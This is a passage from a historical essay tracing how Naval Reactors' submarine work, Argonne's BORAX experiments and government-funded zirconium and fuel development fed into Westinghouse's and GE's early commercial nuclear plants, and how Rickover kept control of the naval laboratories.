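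The design of the main coolant pumps also came from the submarines. In an ordinary pump, water can leak out where the shaft passes through the casing. The naval design enclosed the motor and pump together so that no shaft crossed the pressure boundary. Westinghouse made larger versions for Shippingport and used pumps of this type again at Yankee. For its big plants, it later went back to pumps with a shaft seal.

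Yankee had four cooling loops, each with its own steam generator. Shippingport's steam generators, which were enlarged versions of naval ones, had been less developed than its pumps. Duncan writes that trouble with the steam system was the main cause of lost operating time in Shippingport's first four years.

The reactor vessel owed more to Shippingport than to the submarines, which used much smaller ones. One of Naval Reactors' design objectives for Shippingport was that the vessel should "make a significant contribution to the technology" of building large high-pressure vessels, so the AEC was deliberately paying a manufacturer, Combustion Engineering, to learn how to make them. In 1966 a vessel for a later Westinghouse plant, Connecticut Yankee, left Chattanooga, Tennessee, by barge. The caption of a photograph reproduced in Gammell's *Connecticut Yankee and Millstone* calls that vessel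 the largest in the world. Combustion Engineering probably built it too, since the company made its reactor vessels in Chattanooga.

Reactor designers also needed to predict how a core would behave before building it. Robert Brodsky, a member of Rickover's Washington staff, specialized in using computers for reactor physics and design, and the naval project became a center for information on programs for this work. At Bettis, engineers wrote programs for the IBM 704 that calculated how reactor temperatures would respond to a sudden change. The Commerce Department issued two of them, ATBAC in 1957 and ART in 1959, according to The Online Books Page's *More about Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory*. Competitors could therefore obtain the programs, but Westinghouse employed the engineers who had written them.

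### How the Navy created a zirconium industry

The metal around the fuel has to let neutrons through, and zirconium absorbs very few of them. In 1947, when hardly anyone made pure zirconium, Rickover chose it as the main structural material for the submarine core. The only American producer of high-purity bars, the Foote Mineral Company of Philadelphia, slowly grew small bars by decomposing a zirconium compound on a hot filament. It made slightly more than 86 pounds in 1948.

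A second process looked better suited to producing large quantities. Researchers at a Bureau of Mines laboratory in Albany, Oregon, following work by the metallurgist William Kroll, used magnesium to turn the same compound into a metallic sponge, which could then be melted. But the resulting metal did not resist corrosion well.

The AEC had put its New York office in charge of buying zirconium. Rickover thought it too slow, and in May 1950 he won the authority to obtain the metal himself. Two months later he approved a plan for Westinghouse to make up to 3,000 pounds a month at Bettis by the filament process. The plant was running a little more than twelve weeks after that. The supply chain behind it was clumsy:

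1. The AEC bought a crude zirconium compound from a single supplier.
2. Oak Ridge removed the hafnium, a metal that occurs with zirconium and absorbs neutrons strongly.
3. The Bureau of Mines made the purified material into sponge.
4. Bettis and Foote refined the sponge into bars.

All the zirconium for the first submarine core came through this chain. By 1952 the sponge had improved so much that Rickover could drop the filament process, and researchers had developed zircaloy-2, an alloy far superior to the original metal. The AEC's Pittsburgh office then offered five-year contracts to companies that would build plants of their own. In 1956, orders for six submarine plants and several for surface ships led it to seek much more. Hewlett and Duncan give these figures, where those from 1952 onward are for sponge and the 1956 quantities are what the producers agreed to supply:

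| Date | Producer | Pounds per year | Price per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Foote Mineral | 86 | $135 to $235 |
| 1952 contract | Carborundum Metals, Akron, New York | 150,000, later 200,000 | about $13.10 |
| 1956 contract | National Distillers, Ashtabula, Ohio | 1,000,000 | $4.50 |
| 1956 contract | Columbia National, Pensacola, Florida | 700,000 | $6.50 to $7.50 |
| 1956 contract | Carborundum Metals, Parkersburg, West Virginia | 500,000 | $7.50 to $8.00 |

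By the time the contracts ran out in 1963, the industry could make more sponge than it could sell, because utilities were building nuclear plants more slowly than expected. Some producers left the business, and the price sometimes fell below $4. The Navy had in effect paid to bring the price down, and any reactor manufacturer could now buy sponge at the lower price.

The combination of materials that Rickover approved in 1955, uranium dioxide fuel in zircaloy tubes, reached Westinghouse's commercial plants in two stages. The fuel rods at Yankee, and later at Connecticut Yankee, contained uranium dioxide, as in Shippingport's blanket, but their tubes were stainless steel. Steel absorbs more neutrons than zirconium, so the fuel needs more enrichment. Zircaloy tubes became standard in the plants that followed. The oxide came first because it solved a problem that every water-cooled reactor had,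 while steel was an acceptable substitute for zircaloy for a few years.

### Teaching the suppliers

In 1956 Westinghouse set up another department outside Bettis, this one to buy components for the submarine fleet. Rickover wanted a name that would not attract opposition in the Navy, and he liked "plant apparatus department". By the end of 1958 the department had orders with 400 suppliers, 21 of which held contracts worth between $1 million and $15 million.

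At first, even experienced makers of power equipment did not believe they had to meet the specifications literally. The department placed an engineer in the factory of every supplier with more than $1 million in orders, and supervisors tracked how many welds each engineer had actually watched. Its staff also reinspected every finished unit before it left the factory. The suppliers thought this unreasonable, but the reinspection found faults that earlier inspections had missed.

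Hewlett and Duncan argue that this is how the commercial nuclear equipment industry began, since the firms that had made pumps, vessels and fuel for the fleet could fill similar orders for power stations. They wrote their history for the AEC and admire Rickover, so they may give him too much credit. Their explanation is still plausible, because a supplier had to fail a few times before it learned to make nuclear equipment, and the Navy's orders were large enough to pay for those failures.

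### Weaver, Simpson and Rengel

The three men who led Bettis and the Shippingport project all rose to senior positions in Westinghouse's power business. Charles Weaver, the laboratory's first manager, became the company's vice president in charge of atomic power development in 1955.

John Simpson succeeded him at Bettis. According to an American Nuclear Society biography, Simpson trained at the Naval Academy but lost his commission because of poor eyesight. He joined Westinghouse's switchboard division, where he met Rickover years before the two went to Oak Ridge. (The biography dates the Shippingport contract to 1951, but it was signed in 1953.) Simpson ran Bettis until 1959, organized a Westinghouse laboratory for rocket reactors, and was president of the company's power systems business from 1969 to 1977.

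Joseph Rengel took over the Shippingport project from Simpson. As the parts began to arrive in 1957, he moved his office to the site and brought whole divisions of Bettis engineers with him, so that the designers of each piece of equipment were there when it was installed. Westinghouse (1968), an issue of the company's engineering magazine about breeder reactors, lists him as vice president and general manager of the Atomic Power Divisions. Philip DeHuff, who had worked on the design of Shippingport's reactor at Bettis, also contributed to the issue.

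These managers knew things no handbook contained, such as which suppliers to trust and how long a new component really took to make. But a few careers are weak evidence of what other employees did. Bettis had more than 2,800 employees in 1956, when Rickover was warning Weaver and Simpson not to spread its engineers too thin. Even the plant apparatus department, which worked for Rickover, started with only six engineers from the laboratory and had to recruit most of the others elsewhere. Hewlett and Duncan write that the Navy project and its schools trained thousands of engineers and technicians, without whom the nuclear industry could hardly have grown so fast in the 1960s. That claim covers the whole industry, and Westinghouse's share of those people may have been modest.

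Expertise also moved from the company's other businesses to the laboratory. In Westinghouse (1958), Gwilym Price, by then chairman, gave Bettis the main credit for Shippingport but added that many other divisions had contributed "know-how, counsel, and components". The company already knew how to build turbines, generators and switchgear, which a utility needed as much as a reactor.

### Why utilities did not want the seed and blanket

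Duncan attributes the industry's rejection of the seed-and-blanket core mainly to cost. The design needed two kinds of fuel element, both expensive to make, while a core with the same slight enrichment throughout needed only one. A uniform core also spread power more evenly.

Naval Reactors and the utilities also wanted different things from their fuel. Rickover's ultimate goal was a core that would last as long as the ship. The *Nautilus* shows why he thought this worth the effort. Its first core cost $4 million and drove it 62,000 miles, while its third cost about $3 million and lasted 140,000 miles. A power station gains much less from a long-lived core, because its operator can shut it down every year or so and put in cheaper fuel. The seed-and-blanket design also used enriched uranium sparingly, but the shortage that had made this so attractive was over by the 1960s.

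In 1963 the Atomic Industrial Forum, an association of utilities, manufacturers and other nuclear firms, asked its members whether further studies of the design were worthwhile. Thirty-nine said yes, often with reservations, including one who wanted to limit the spending. Thirty said no, and several of those saw no technical or economic reason for the design.

Earlier naval studies for the aircraft carrier had considered a uniform core, but Bettis had never built one. Westinghouse therefore had to develop this part of Yankee without a working naval example.

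It is harder to judge how far Rickover's standards carried over. Hewlett and Duncan say that by the end of the 1960s the industry had accepted specifications that had seemed fantastic ten years earlier, but that in the 1970s reactor projects were still struggling with equipment that failed to meet specifications. The written requirements seem to have spread further than the means of enforcing them. Rickover could threaten a supplier with the loss of a whole fleet's orders and put inspectors in its factory for months, while a utility buying one plant had much less power over the same supplier.

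### Connecticut Yankee

The next plant shows how far Westinghouse's commercial business had separated from Naval Reactors. In 1961 Frank Pittman, the AEC's director of reactor development, found that utilities were hesitating to build nuclear plants because of construction risks, difficulty finding sites and a lack of data from working plants. He suggested that the government build one more large station, which a utility would buy once it had run successfully.

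For a short time it seemed that this station might be Rickover's. In February 1962 his staff asked Bettis to evaluate several designs, the largest of 750 megawatts, and told the laboratory not to limit itself to the seed and blanket. On 23 August the AEC instead invited industry to build a plant of proven design with a capacity of at least 400 megawatts. The government would give limited help with research and design, and the utility would provide the site, build the plant and operate it for five years. Duncan thinks opponents within the AEC probably kept the project from Rickover. He received money for a separate study of a large seed-and-blanket reactor.

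The invitation led to Connecticut Yankee, a Westinghouse pressurized-water reactor with a slightly enriched core at Haddam Neck, Connecticut. Eleven New England utilities sponsored it. The plant first produced electricity in August 1967 and entered commercial service on 1 January 1968, with an initial capacity of 490 megawatts. Duncan gives 580 megawatts, presumably the output the owners expected to reach later.

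Connecticut Yankee's initial capacity was about eight times what Shippingport had reached ten years earlier. Yankee and Connecticut Yankee were the larger plants that Hafstad's staff had wanted in 1953, but a private company and its customers built them, with some public help.

### How much of the product was naval

The submarine program gave Westinghouse the pressurized-water circuit, the sealed pumps, the basic steam generator, most of what engineers knew about how metals behave in hot water, and a cheap supply of zirconium. Whether oxide fuel and the large reactor vessel also came from naval work depends on whether Shippingport counts as naval. The AEC paid for both as part of that civilian project, but Rickover's office ran it and Bettis did much of the work. It is hard to imagine either the fuel or the vessel in that form without the naval organization.

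Westinghouse itself contributed most in areas that affected the price of electricity. Electricity from Shippingport had cost about 64 mills per kilowatt-hour. Simpson wrote in January 1968 that the light-water plants then on sale would produce it for less than 5. His figure deserves some suspicion because he was promoting plants that nobody had yet finished. But the expected savings came mainly from larger reactors and cheaper fuel, and the Navy needed neither a 500-megawatt reactor nor fuel that competed with coal. Most of Yankee's reactor technology had come from government work, but that work had not shown whether a utility could make money with it.

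Simpson credited the rapid progress of the water reactor to a joint effort by utilities, the AEC and manufacturers. He did not mention the Navy, though he had spent a decade working with Rickover. He was trying to persuade the government and the utilities to share the cost of Westinghouse's next product, a breeder reactor, because he thought no beneficiary could be expected to pay for it alone.

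## General Electric's more indirect route to the boiling-water reactor

Westinghouse's commercial reactors largely came out of the submarine program, but GE's mostly did not. Knolls, the laboratory GE ran for the AEC, spent its first years of Navy work on a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. By the time Knolls had a water-cooled reactor running, GE had sold a boiling-water plant to a utility.

### A civilian project that turned naval

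The sodium reactor grew out of work for both the Navy and the AEC. In May 1946 GE engineers under Cramer LaPierre, who liked the idea of liquid metal as a coolant, proposed to the Navy a study of a nuclear-powered destroyer. This led to Project Genie, a two-year Navy contract worth more than $2 million for research on using liquid metals to transfer heat. Meanwhile Knolls was designing its sodium-cooled power-breeder for the AEC.

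By early 1949, according to Hewlett and Duncan, GE's leaders knew that the breeder had little chance of breeding. The first estimates, based on fragmentary physics data, were wrong. GE still wanted to build the reactor because it might generate electricity or drive a submarine. Rickover had been avoiding GE's submarine offer since 1948 because he suspected the company was looking for someone to support a reactor that had lost its purpose. To his dismay, a group at Knolls estimated in April 1949 that a submarine reactor would take almost a decade and cost $54 million, with an experimental plant on a surface ship as an intermediate step.

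The AEC gave GE until 15 February 1950 to make its case for the breeder. GE submitted a summary that lacked the details needed for a reliable evaluation, and Kenneth Kingdon, the technical director at Knolls, could not assure Rickover that the reactor would serve as a prototype for a ship. On 17 March the AEC declined to build the breeder, and in April Knolls turned to the submarine.

Much of the work on the breeder also applied to the submarine reactor, according to *Atomic Power for Peace*, a 1955 special issue of the company's engineering magazine, *General Electric Review*. At this stage, then, technology was moving from a civilian project to a naval one.

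### Leaks at West Milton and in the Seawolf

The hardest part of the plant was the steam generator, where hot sodium and water flowed on opposite sides of a metal wall. Even a small leak between them could be disastrous, so Knolls gave the tubes double walls and put mercury in the gap. Mercury in the sodium, or steam in the mercury, meant that a wall had failed.

The prototype at West Milton, near Schenectady, was not ready until the spring of 1955, two years after Westinghouse's in Idaho. At first it ran well. In June it operated at full power for the equivalent of more than 2,000 miles at sea, and on 18 July Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, threw a switch that sent some of its power to local homes and farms. But also in July, traces of mercury appeared in the sodium. By the end of the summer each superheater, a unit that heats steam beyond its boiling point, had also developed a leak.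 Touran blames the type of steel, which was incompatible with the sodium. Knolls could bypass the superheaters and accept less power, but a submarine could not go to sea with an unreliable steam generator.

By then the shipyard was installing the same kind of plant in the submarine *Seawolf*. During a full-power run on 19 August 1956, a leak of sodium-potassium alloy, which had replaced the mercury, contributed to two cracks in the steam piping. Early in November Rickover told the AEC that he would replace the reactor with a water-cooled one like the one in the *Nautilus*. He described sodium plants as "expensive to build, complex to operate" and slow to repair. Engineers might have solved the leaks if necessary, but the *Nautilus* worked so well that the Navy no longer needed a second type of reactor. The *Seawolf* made her first sea trials in February 1957 at reduced power, still using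 the sodium-cooled reactor.

Knolls moved to pressurized water slowly. It had begun work on another submarine reactor in 1953 but spent much of the next two years investigating several coolants. Early in 1955 Rickover found that the laboratory had so little reliable engineering data that he considered giving the job to Bettis. He left it at Knolls partly because he wanted a competitor to Westinghouse in water reactors. His project officer thought that Bettis would be faster and cheaper, but that the project was the best way to bring Knolls into the technology. When the prototype started up in August 1958, Bettis already had a newer submarine reactor in series production, so Knolls lost its chance to supply the fleet's standard plant.

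These dates are the best evidence against the common claim. In 1955, the year GE sold its first large power reactor, Naval Reactors considered GE's naval laboratory inexperienced with water. The leaks also do not explain why GE chose another reactor type for its commercial business, because GE announced that choice in April 1955, three months before the first sign of mercury.

The sodium reactor did influence one civilian plant, the 75-megawatt Hallam station in Nebraska. Touran writes that Hallam drew heavily on the West Milton prototype, but Atomics International built it, not General Electric. Hallam had trouble with its moderator, and the local utility decided not to buy the plant from the AEC.

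### The BORAX experiments

The Navy's designers had kept their water under pressure partly because they expected steam bubbles to make a reactor erratic. Samuel Untermyer, who worked at Argonne National Laboratory, thought bubbles would steady it. In 1952 he suggested that a boiling reactor might be practical, according to Argonne. Idaho National Laboratory's *Imagining the Worst* (2024) traces his idea to an accident in Chicago in which a control rod came out of a small research reactor.

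The cooling water is also the moderator. When it boils, the steam is far less dense than the liquid it displaces, so it slows fewer neutrons and the reaction weakens without anyone touching the controls.

Untermyer won the support of Walter Zinn, Argonne's director, and of the AEC. Their Boiling Water Reactor Experiment, or BORAX, stood in an open tank ten feet across in the Idaho desert. It was ready in May 1953, and over the next fourteen months the team ran more than 200 tests, often pulling out a control rod by remote control from a nearby trailer. The water boiled violently, sometimes shooting 150 feet into the air, and passing tourists reported a geyser. Each time, the reactor shut itself down before its aluminum fuel plates could melt.

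Untermyer also wanted to show that boiling could not always protect a reactor. On 22 July 1954 the team ejected a rod as forcefully as they could, and the reactor exploded with the force of three or four sticks of dynamite. The blast was more powerful than Zinn had expected. A fast enough power surge can destroy the fuel before the water has time to boil. This happened in January 1961 at SL-1, a small boiling-water reactor that Argonne had designed for the Army, when a worker pulled a control rod out about 20 inches. The explosion killed three men.

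Argonne's second BORAX reactor was twice the size of the first. The team later connected it to a 1925 turbine from an abandoned sawmill plant near Albuquerque, and on the night of 17 July 1955 it supplied electricity to the town of Arco, Idaho, for just over an hour.

By then the AEC had also approved a proper power plant at Argonne's own site in Illinois, the Experimental Boiling Water Reactor (EBWR), designed to produce 5 megawatts of electricity. *Boiling Water Reactor*, a report written before construction, estimated the cost at $3.5 million including the building. Touran's figure of $17 million also covers research and development. The earlier report also lists what was still uncertain, including how well the fuel would resist corrosion, how much radioactivity the steam would carry to the turbine, and whether the reactor would be stable. The AEC paid for this work as part of its civilian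 program, and neither Naval Reactors nor Knolls ran it.

### Selling Dresden

GE's first large customer chose the boiling-water reactor after its own study. In 1953 four electric utilities and Bechtel, an engineering and construction firm, made an agreement with the AEC that let them study power reactors. They wanted a type that they could build soon and that might later compete on price. Calling themselves the Nuclear Power Group, they chose boiling water, which Argonne had by then tested extensively. GE worked with them on a design and a cost estimate.

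Meanwhile, GE was preparing to sell reactors. In 1953 it had put its nuclear work into one division under Francis McCune, whose job included developing commercial reactors independently of the Navy and Knolls. In March 1955 the division added an Atomic Power Equipment Department for peacetime products. In June the department offered four types of small research reactor, rated from 30 to 5,000 kilowatts.

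The power plant was far larger. On 22 July 1955 GE contracted with Commonwealth Edison, a Chicago utility and a member of the group, to build a 180-megawatt station at Dresden, Illinois, for $45 million. *General Electric Review* called it probably the largest single-unit sale in the company's history. By then three more utilities had joined the group, and its seven utilities had about a seventh of the country's generating capacity. GE signed the contract for this boiling-water reactor while it was celebrating its sodium reactor. Strauss had switched on the power from West Milton on 18 July, and the *Seawolf* had been launched at Groton, Connecticut, on 21 July.

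The price came to $250 per kilowatt, about a fifth of what the government and Duquesne spent per kilowatt to build Shippingport. In 1956 McCune told a congressional committee that without substantial later orders "we will lose considerable sums on the Dresden station", and that GE had known this when it signed. Developing the fuel was especially expensive. GE was in effect paying to enter a market, as it later did on a larger scale with turnkey contracts.

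Bruce Prentice, who had managed the GE study that led to the sale, wrote in the special issue that nobody had asked the government to spend "one cent" on Dresden. This was true of the plant itself, but the group had chosen a boiling-water reactor because of experiments the AEC had paid for.

### GE's change to Argonne's design

GE did more than enlarge BORAX, because a plain boiling reactor lost power just when a utility needed more. When customers used more electricity, the turbine drew more steam and the pressure in the reactor fell. Some of the water in the core then flashed into steam, and the extra bubbles reduced the reactor's power.

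GE's solution was the dual cycle. In the 1955 design, about half the heat left the reactor as steam at 600 pounds per square inch and went straight to the turbine. The other half left as hot water and flowed into a lower-pressure tank, where part of it became steam for a later stage of the turbine. Pumps returned the rest, now cooler, to the reactor. When demand rose, the turbine took more steam from the tank, so more cool water went back to the core. This water suppressed bubbles in the core, which raised the power.

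With the extra tank and pumps, the plant lost some of the simplicity that made boiling water attractive. GE expected it to turn 26 percent of its heat into electricity, compared with 33 to 38 percent for a good conventional station. The company argued that a pressurized-water reactor would need three or four times the pressure to match the plant's efficiency.

### The private test plant at Vallecitos

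To prepare for Dresden, GE created a 1,600-acre nuclear laboratory at Vallecitos, California, and built a small boiling-water reactor there. Touran writes that the money was entirely private. ASME's *#128 Vallecitos Boiling Water Reactor* calls the plant a collaboration between GE and Pacific Gas and Electric, another member of the Nuclear Power Group, with Bechtel as engineering contractor.

Vallecitos was about the size of the AEC's EBWR, so Senator Clinton Anderson pressed McCune on what GE would learn from it that it could not learn from the AEC's reactor. Vallecitos had the dual cycle, which the EBWR lacked, and ran at 1,000 pounds per square inch instead of about 600. GE also used it to test fuel and controls for Dresden and to train staff. Between October 1957 and December 1963, the plant sent about 40,000 megawatt-hours to the public grid. A 5-megawatt plant running continuously would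 have produced more than six times as much, so GE clearly did not build Vallecitos to make money from electricity.

GE's later development work again used public money. A four-and-a-half-year research program for the AEC at Big Rock Point, a Michigan plant that started up in 1962, used high-power cores of a kind first tested at Vallecitos.

### What GE got from government work

The best-documented transfer to GE is the boiling reactor, along with Untermyer, who had proposed it. He came to GE from Argonne, not Knolls. He co-wrote the November 1955 article about Dresden in GE's magazine, and ASME describes him as a GE engineer on the Vallecitos project.

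The EBWR's contribution is easy to overstate, because the reactor did not start up until 1956, after GE had signed the contract. Argonne called it a forerunner of commercial plants such as Dresden, in a film quoted by the Lyncean Group's *Remembering the Importance of the Boiling Reactor Experiments (BORAX) Conducted in Idaho*. Its results could still reassure GE and its customers about details such as turbine contamination, which Argonne found was not serious even with the reactor at five times its rated heat.

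GE's own description of its early boiling-water plants supports this. Around the time Dresden was nearing completion, the company listed its first generation as Dresden, Vallecitos, the EBWR, BORAX and SPERT (a series of safety-test reactors in Idaho). The list, given in the American Nuclear Society's *Friday Matinee Special Feature*, includes no naval reactors. GE had little reason to hide a naval connection, because it readily advertised West Milton.

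Dresden's fuel is the strongest evidence that GE drew on the Navy's work. The 1955 design used rods of slightly enriched uranium dioxide inside zirconium channels. Rickover had chosen uranium dioxide for Shippingport's blanket only that April, and the Navy had created the zirconium industry. Touran writes that boiling-water reactors could mostly rely on materials and fuel work already done for pressurized water. This makes it fairly clear that GE benefited from the Navy's technical work, but does not show how the knowledge reached the company. The Navy's work also did not give GE a finished product. Vallecitos used plates clad in stainless steel, and Dresden's fuel still needed the expensive development that McCune described.

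GE may also have used the naval program's work on water chemistry. Naval Reactors had paid for basic studies of how hot water deposits radioactive material around a plant, and Westinghouse's submarine project had produced methods for purifying the coolant. Dresden's designers planned to run part of the reactor water continuously through a filter and a demineralizer, for much the same reason. But they could also have drawn on the AEC's civilian research or GE's long experience with steam plants.

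Dresden's building probably drew on the West Milton prototype too. GE had housed the prototype in a steel sphere 225 feet across, to contain any radioactivity after an accident, and it housed Dresden in a 200-foot sphere. General Electric Review describes both without connecting them, but GE had just built the first sphere and is unlikely to have designed the second from scratch.

Hanford gave GE years of experience running very large reactors, which Westinghouse lacked. The company added a fourth reactor to the plutonium plant and claimed to have built up knowledge of reactor engineering, metallurgy and chemistry there. This experience must have helped with operations and staffing. It was less useful for designing a power plant, since the Hanford reactors used graphite as the moderator, ran at low temperatures and produced heat that was unwanted. A power reactor also needed fuel that could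 survive for a long time at high temperatures, which was a different problem.

It is hard to say how many people moved from Knolls to GE's commercial nuclear work. While GE was designing Dresden, it had 2,250 scientists and engineers in its four nuclear departments, three of which worked for the government. Rickover, an angry customer in a wider dispute with McCune over Knolls, accused him of trying to move its best engineers to commercial projects. The new commercial department had staff in Schenectady, so engineers could have changed jobs without moving house. But Rickover's accusation does not show how many did, and nothing suggests that Knolls sent over a ready-made design team.

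GE also used its naval work to impress utilities. In an advertisement for its turbines in the November 1955 issue, it boasted that a GE machine had generated America's first commercial nuclear electricity, at West Milton. It is unclear how much this helped, since the Nuclear Power Group had made its own technical study and picked a different kind of reactor from the one in the advertisement.

### Two different lineages

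| | Westinghouse | GE |
|---|---|---|
| First naval prototype | Pressurized water, 1953 | Liquid sodium, 1955 |
| Source of the commercial type | Submarine reactor developed by Argonne and Bettis | BORAX experiments at Argonne |
| Pilot power plant | Shippingport, 60 megawatts, mostly public money | Vallecitos, about 5 megawatts, private money |
| First large commercial plant | Yankee, in service late 1960 | Dresden, first power April 1960 |

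Both companies sold a type of reactor that the government had paid to prove. Westinghouse had developed its type under contract and already employed many of the people who knew it best. GE adopted its type from a laboratory it did not run, then had to build up its own experience. Dresden would probably have come later or cost more without the naval work on zirconium and oxide fuel. Most of GE's evidence that a boiling reactor was safe to sell came from BORAX.

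GE also had to take a larger technical step than Westinghouse. Yankee first reached full power at 110 megawatts, according to Touran, a little under twice the output of Shippingport, which the government had built first. Dresden was 36 times the size of the EBWR, and GE sold it before the EBWR had run. GE paid for part of this step itself, by funding work at Vallecitos and accepting an expected loss on Dresden. Even so, Dresden produced power several months before Yankee went into service.

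GE's executives were more cautious about when such plants would pay. In 1958 they told Senator Henry Dworshak of Idaho that boiling-water reactors would compete with new coal, oil and gas plants by 1970. The company's internal target was 1965.

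## How Naval Reactors kept the laboratories apart from the companies' commercial work

Francis McCune, whose division sold the Dresden plant, was also the GE executive responsible for Knolls. He had to find engineers for both the naval laboratory and the new commercial business, which needed much the same people. Westinghouse had a similar problem. Rickover placed some of his orders partly to create a civilian reactor industry, but he objected when a company moved good engineers away from naval work or questioned his authority over a laboratory. His controls therefore mainly protected the naval work and did much less to stop a company from using what its employees had learned.

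### Mission, staff and design decisions

At first, the engineers at Bettis worked only on the submarine reactor because Westinghouse had chosen to devote its atomic power division to that project. No law required this, and the early contract was vague about who decided what. GE had never agreed to such a limit at Knolls.

Rickover approved appointments to the key technical posts at the laboratories and influenced how they organized their work. This made it harder for a company to fill an important job with whoever it could spare. In the autumn of 1955, when Bettis began designing a reactor for a faster attack submarine, Rickover persuaded the laboratory to start the project with people who knew the *Nautilus* reactor and the smaller one that followed it. But these people worked for Westinghouse, and approving their appointments did not give Rickover any right to keep them in their jobs.

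Naval Reactors kept the main design decisions for itself. The Navy's request for the faster submarine reached Bettis on 20 September 1955. In October Rickover's office set the new reactor's power, and within another month it had agreed with Bettis on the number of control rods and the sizes of the core and pressure vessel. Smaller questions also went to Washington. When Rickover's staff could not agree which of two steam generators was better for an earlier class of submarine, he decided to use both. Some of his staff had expected to lose this detailed control as the number of projects grew, but they found they could tighten it.

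This made it hard for a laboratory to pursue its own scientific interests at the Navy's expense, as Knolls had done with its breeder. Rickover's authority over design came from the government's ownership of the laboratories, his posts in both the Navy and the AEC, and his ability to give the next project to a competitor. According to the foreword to Duncan's book, he also had representatives in shipyards and manufacturing firms, known as "Rickover's spies", who wrote him weekly reports that nobody else saw.

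Only the control on outsiders' access had a firm basis in law, because secret reactor work required a security clearance. The clearance requirement kept competitors out of Bettis but did little to separate Bettis from Westinghouse, because the laboratory's staff already worked for the company. Rickover could also decide how much of a project to share, as he had at Shippingport.

### Separate organizations for buying

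By the spring of 1956 the Navy's plans committed Bettis to supplying at least twenty propulsion plants, barely three years after the first prototype had run. Rickover worried that the laboratory was growing too large to be effective and that its best engineers would end up chasing suppliers. The Navy would have taken over the contracts, but he thought its procedures too slow and its standards too low. The AEC could not help, because the equipment was for Navy ships. He therefore had Westinghouse set up the plant apparatus department outside Bettis.

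Bettis bought the components for prototypes and for the first plant of each type. The new department bought all the components except the cores for every later plant of the same type. It was separate from Westinghouse's commercial equipment business and worked closely with Rickover's office. Its general manager, William Borden, was a lawyer who had been executive director of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and one of Rickover's most trusted allies in Congress. Rickover later arranged for his former senior technical representative at Bettis to become one of Borden's assistants.

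The department spared the Bettis designers most production work and kept purchasing out of the Navy's ordinary system. It was less effective at separating buyer from seller, because Borden's staff were Westinghouse employees and Westinghouse made coolant pumps. The arrangement depended almost entirely on Rickover's influence over the company.

For cores he relied on competition. Late in 1955 his staff could find only four or five companies with any hope of qualifying to make them, and one of these was Westinghouse's own atomic fuel department. Naval Reactors could have let the company that ran the design laboratory also make most of the product. The orders went elsewhere:

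| Manufacturer | Cores for the standard attack submarine reactor, to 1966 |
|---|---|
| United Nuclear | 42 |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 31 |
| Metals & Controls | 26 |
| Westinghouse, atomic fuel department | 8 |
| Combustion Engineering | 2 |
| Bettis | 1 |

The figures do not show whether Westinghouse lost the bidding or had better uses for its factories, but running Bettis did not guarantee it the production work. Rickover's rule against using government buildings let him take an order away from a manufacturer without leaving the government with an idle factory.

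He also insisted that the AEC negotiate and administer the core contracts, even though the Navy paid for them. He argued that the technology was still changing and needed close ties to the laboratories. Hewlett and Duncan point out that the arrangement also kept core manufacture entirely under his control, an advantage the official correspondence never mentioned.

### McCune's proposal for surface ships

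Rickover never had the same influence at Knolls. By 1955 he had been arguing with GE for five years about making Knolls a laboratory for his projects alone. He and McCune argued mostly about how many engineers GE should recruit for the laboratory, a dispute that grew out of the older question of who ran it.

In 1955 McCune went to Rear Admiral Albert Mumma, the head of the Bureau of Ships, with a plan that would have bypassed Rickover. GE would study reactors for surface ships with the naval architects Gibbs & Cox and the Bath Iron Works, a Maine shipyard known for its destroyers. McCune thought industry could produce reactors and turbines for ships commercially. If GE built nuclear facilities with its own money, it could explore such uses without a government contract.

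Rickover replied that the plan had no technical substance. It treated the reactor, which was the hard part, as one more component for someone to develop later. Everyone wanted a lighter, cheaper and more powerful plant, he said, but engineers first needed a sound idea that would make one possible. He had evaluated dozens of similar proposals and called this one "political", meaning that its real purpose was to win Navy contracts.

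In April 1956 McCune offered to pay a quarter of the study's cost. In return GE wanted "complete freedom to select the personnel" and sole responsibility for directing the work. Rickover would never have accepted this. During this argument he accused GE of trying to move the best engineers from Knolls to its commercial projects. He also said that a Navy study outside his control would harm the naval projects already under way at Knolls.

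Mumma gave the three companies a contract anyway. Rickover's office was formally part of Mumma's bureau, and its control of Knolls did not stop the bureau from hiring GE for other work. In July 1957, after a year of work, the companies concluded that a gas-cooled reactor was the most promising way to make a plant small and light enough for a large destroyer or frigate. Naval Reactors had studied gas cooling for years and rejected it for naval use, and it easily refuted the claim that the proposed reactor would save much weight.

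McCune and the naval architect William Francis Gibbs kept taking their case to senior officials, including Lewis Strauss at the AEC and the Secretaries of the Navy and Defense. Mumma, Chief of Naval Operations Admiral Arleigh Burke and two of Burke's predecessors encouraged them without openly backing the plan. Rickover did not manage to stop it until late 1958, more than three years after McCune first presented it.

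### The case for each side

GE could argue that Rickover was damaging a valuable scientific staff. Knolls had talented scientists with a wide range of interests, and Hewlett and Duncan consider its work outstanding in some areas of research. In GE's view, Rickover wanted to replace them with well-qualified but narrow engineers.

GE also objected on principle. Rickover already had more control over Bettis than a customer usually has. If he gained the same control at Knolls, he might set a precedent for the Navy's relationship with its contractors that contradicted what GE called its "customer policy". The phrase presumably meant that the customer decided what to buy while GE decided who would work on it and how. GE had good reason to resist such a precedent because it had many other government contracts.

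The admirals who listened to McCune respected Naval Reactors, but they doubted that the Navy should let one technical group decide which reactor ideas deserved study. Rickover's hostility to outside proposals made it easy to suspect that he was protecting a monopoly. He seems to have been right about the gas-cooled reactor, but the plan would have reduced his own power, and the Navy had nobody else with comparable expertise to check his judgment.

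Rickover's best argument was that Knolls was struggling in 1955 with both its sodium prototype and its next submarine reactor, so GE could hardly claim that the laboratory had engineers to spare. McCune's offer was also less of a private venture than his talk of building facilities at no cost to the government suggested, because the Navy would have paid three-quarters of the cost of a study that GE alone controlled.

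Bettis accepted Rickover's control and produced the fleet's standard reactor, while Knolls resisted and fell behind. Rickover's methods surely account for some of the difference, but it is impossible to say how much, because sodium would have caused trouble under any management and Knolls also had to change its purpose halfway through.

GE did not get the freedom it wanted in naval work. In October 1959 Rickover had it set up its own version of Westinghouse's purchasing department, called the "machinery apparatus operation". But by then GE had already sold Dresden and had run its private test reactor at Vallecitos for two years. Rickover won the dispute over control of the naval laboratory and its engineers, but this did not give him a veto over GE's commercial business.

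### What still passed between them

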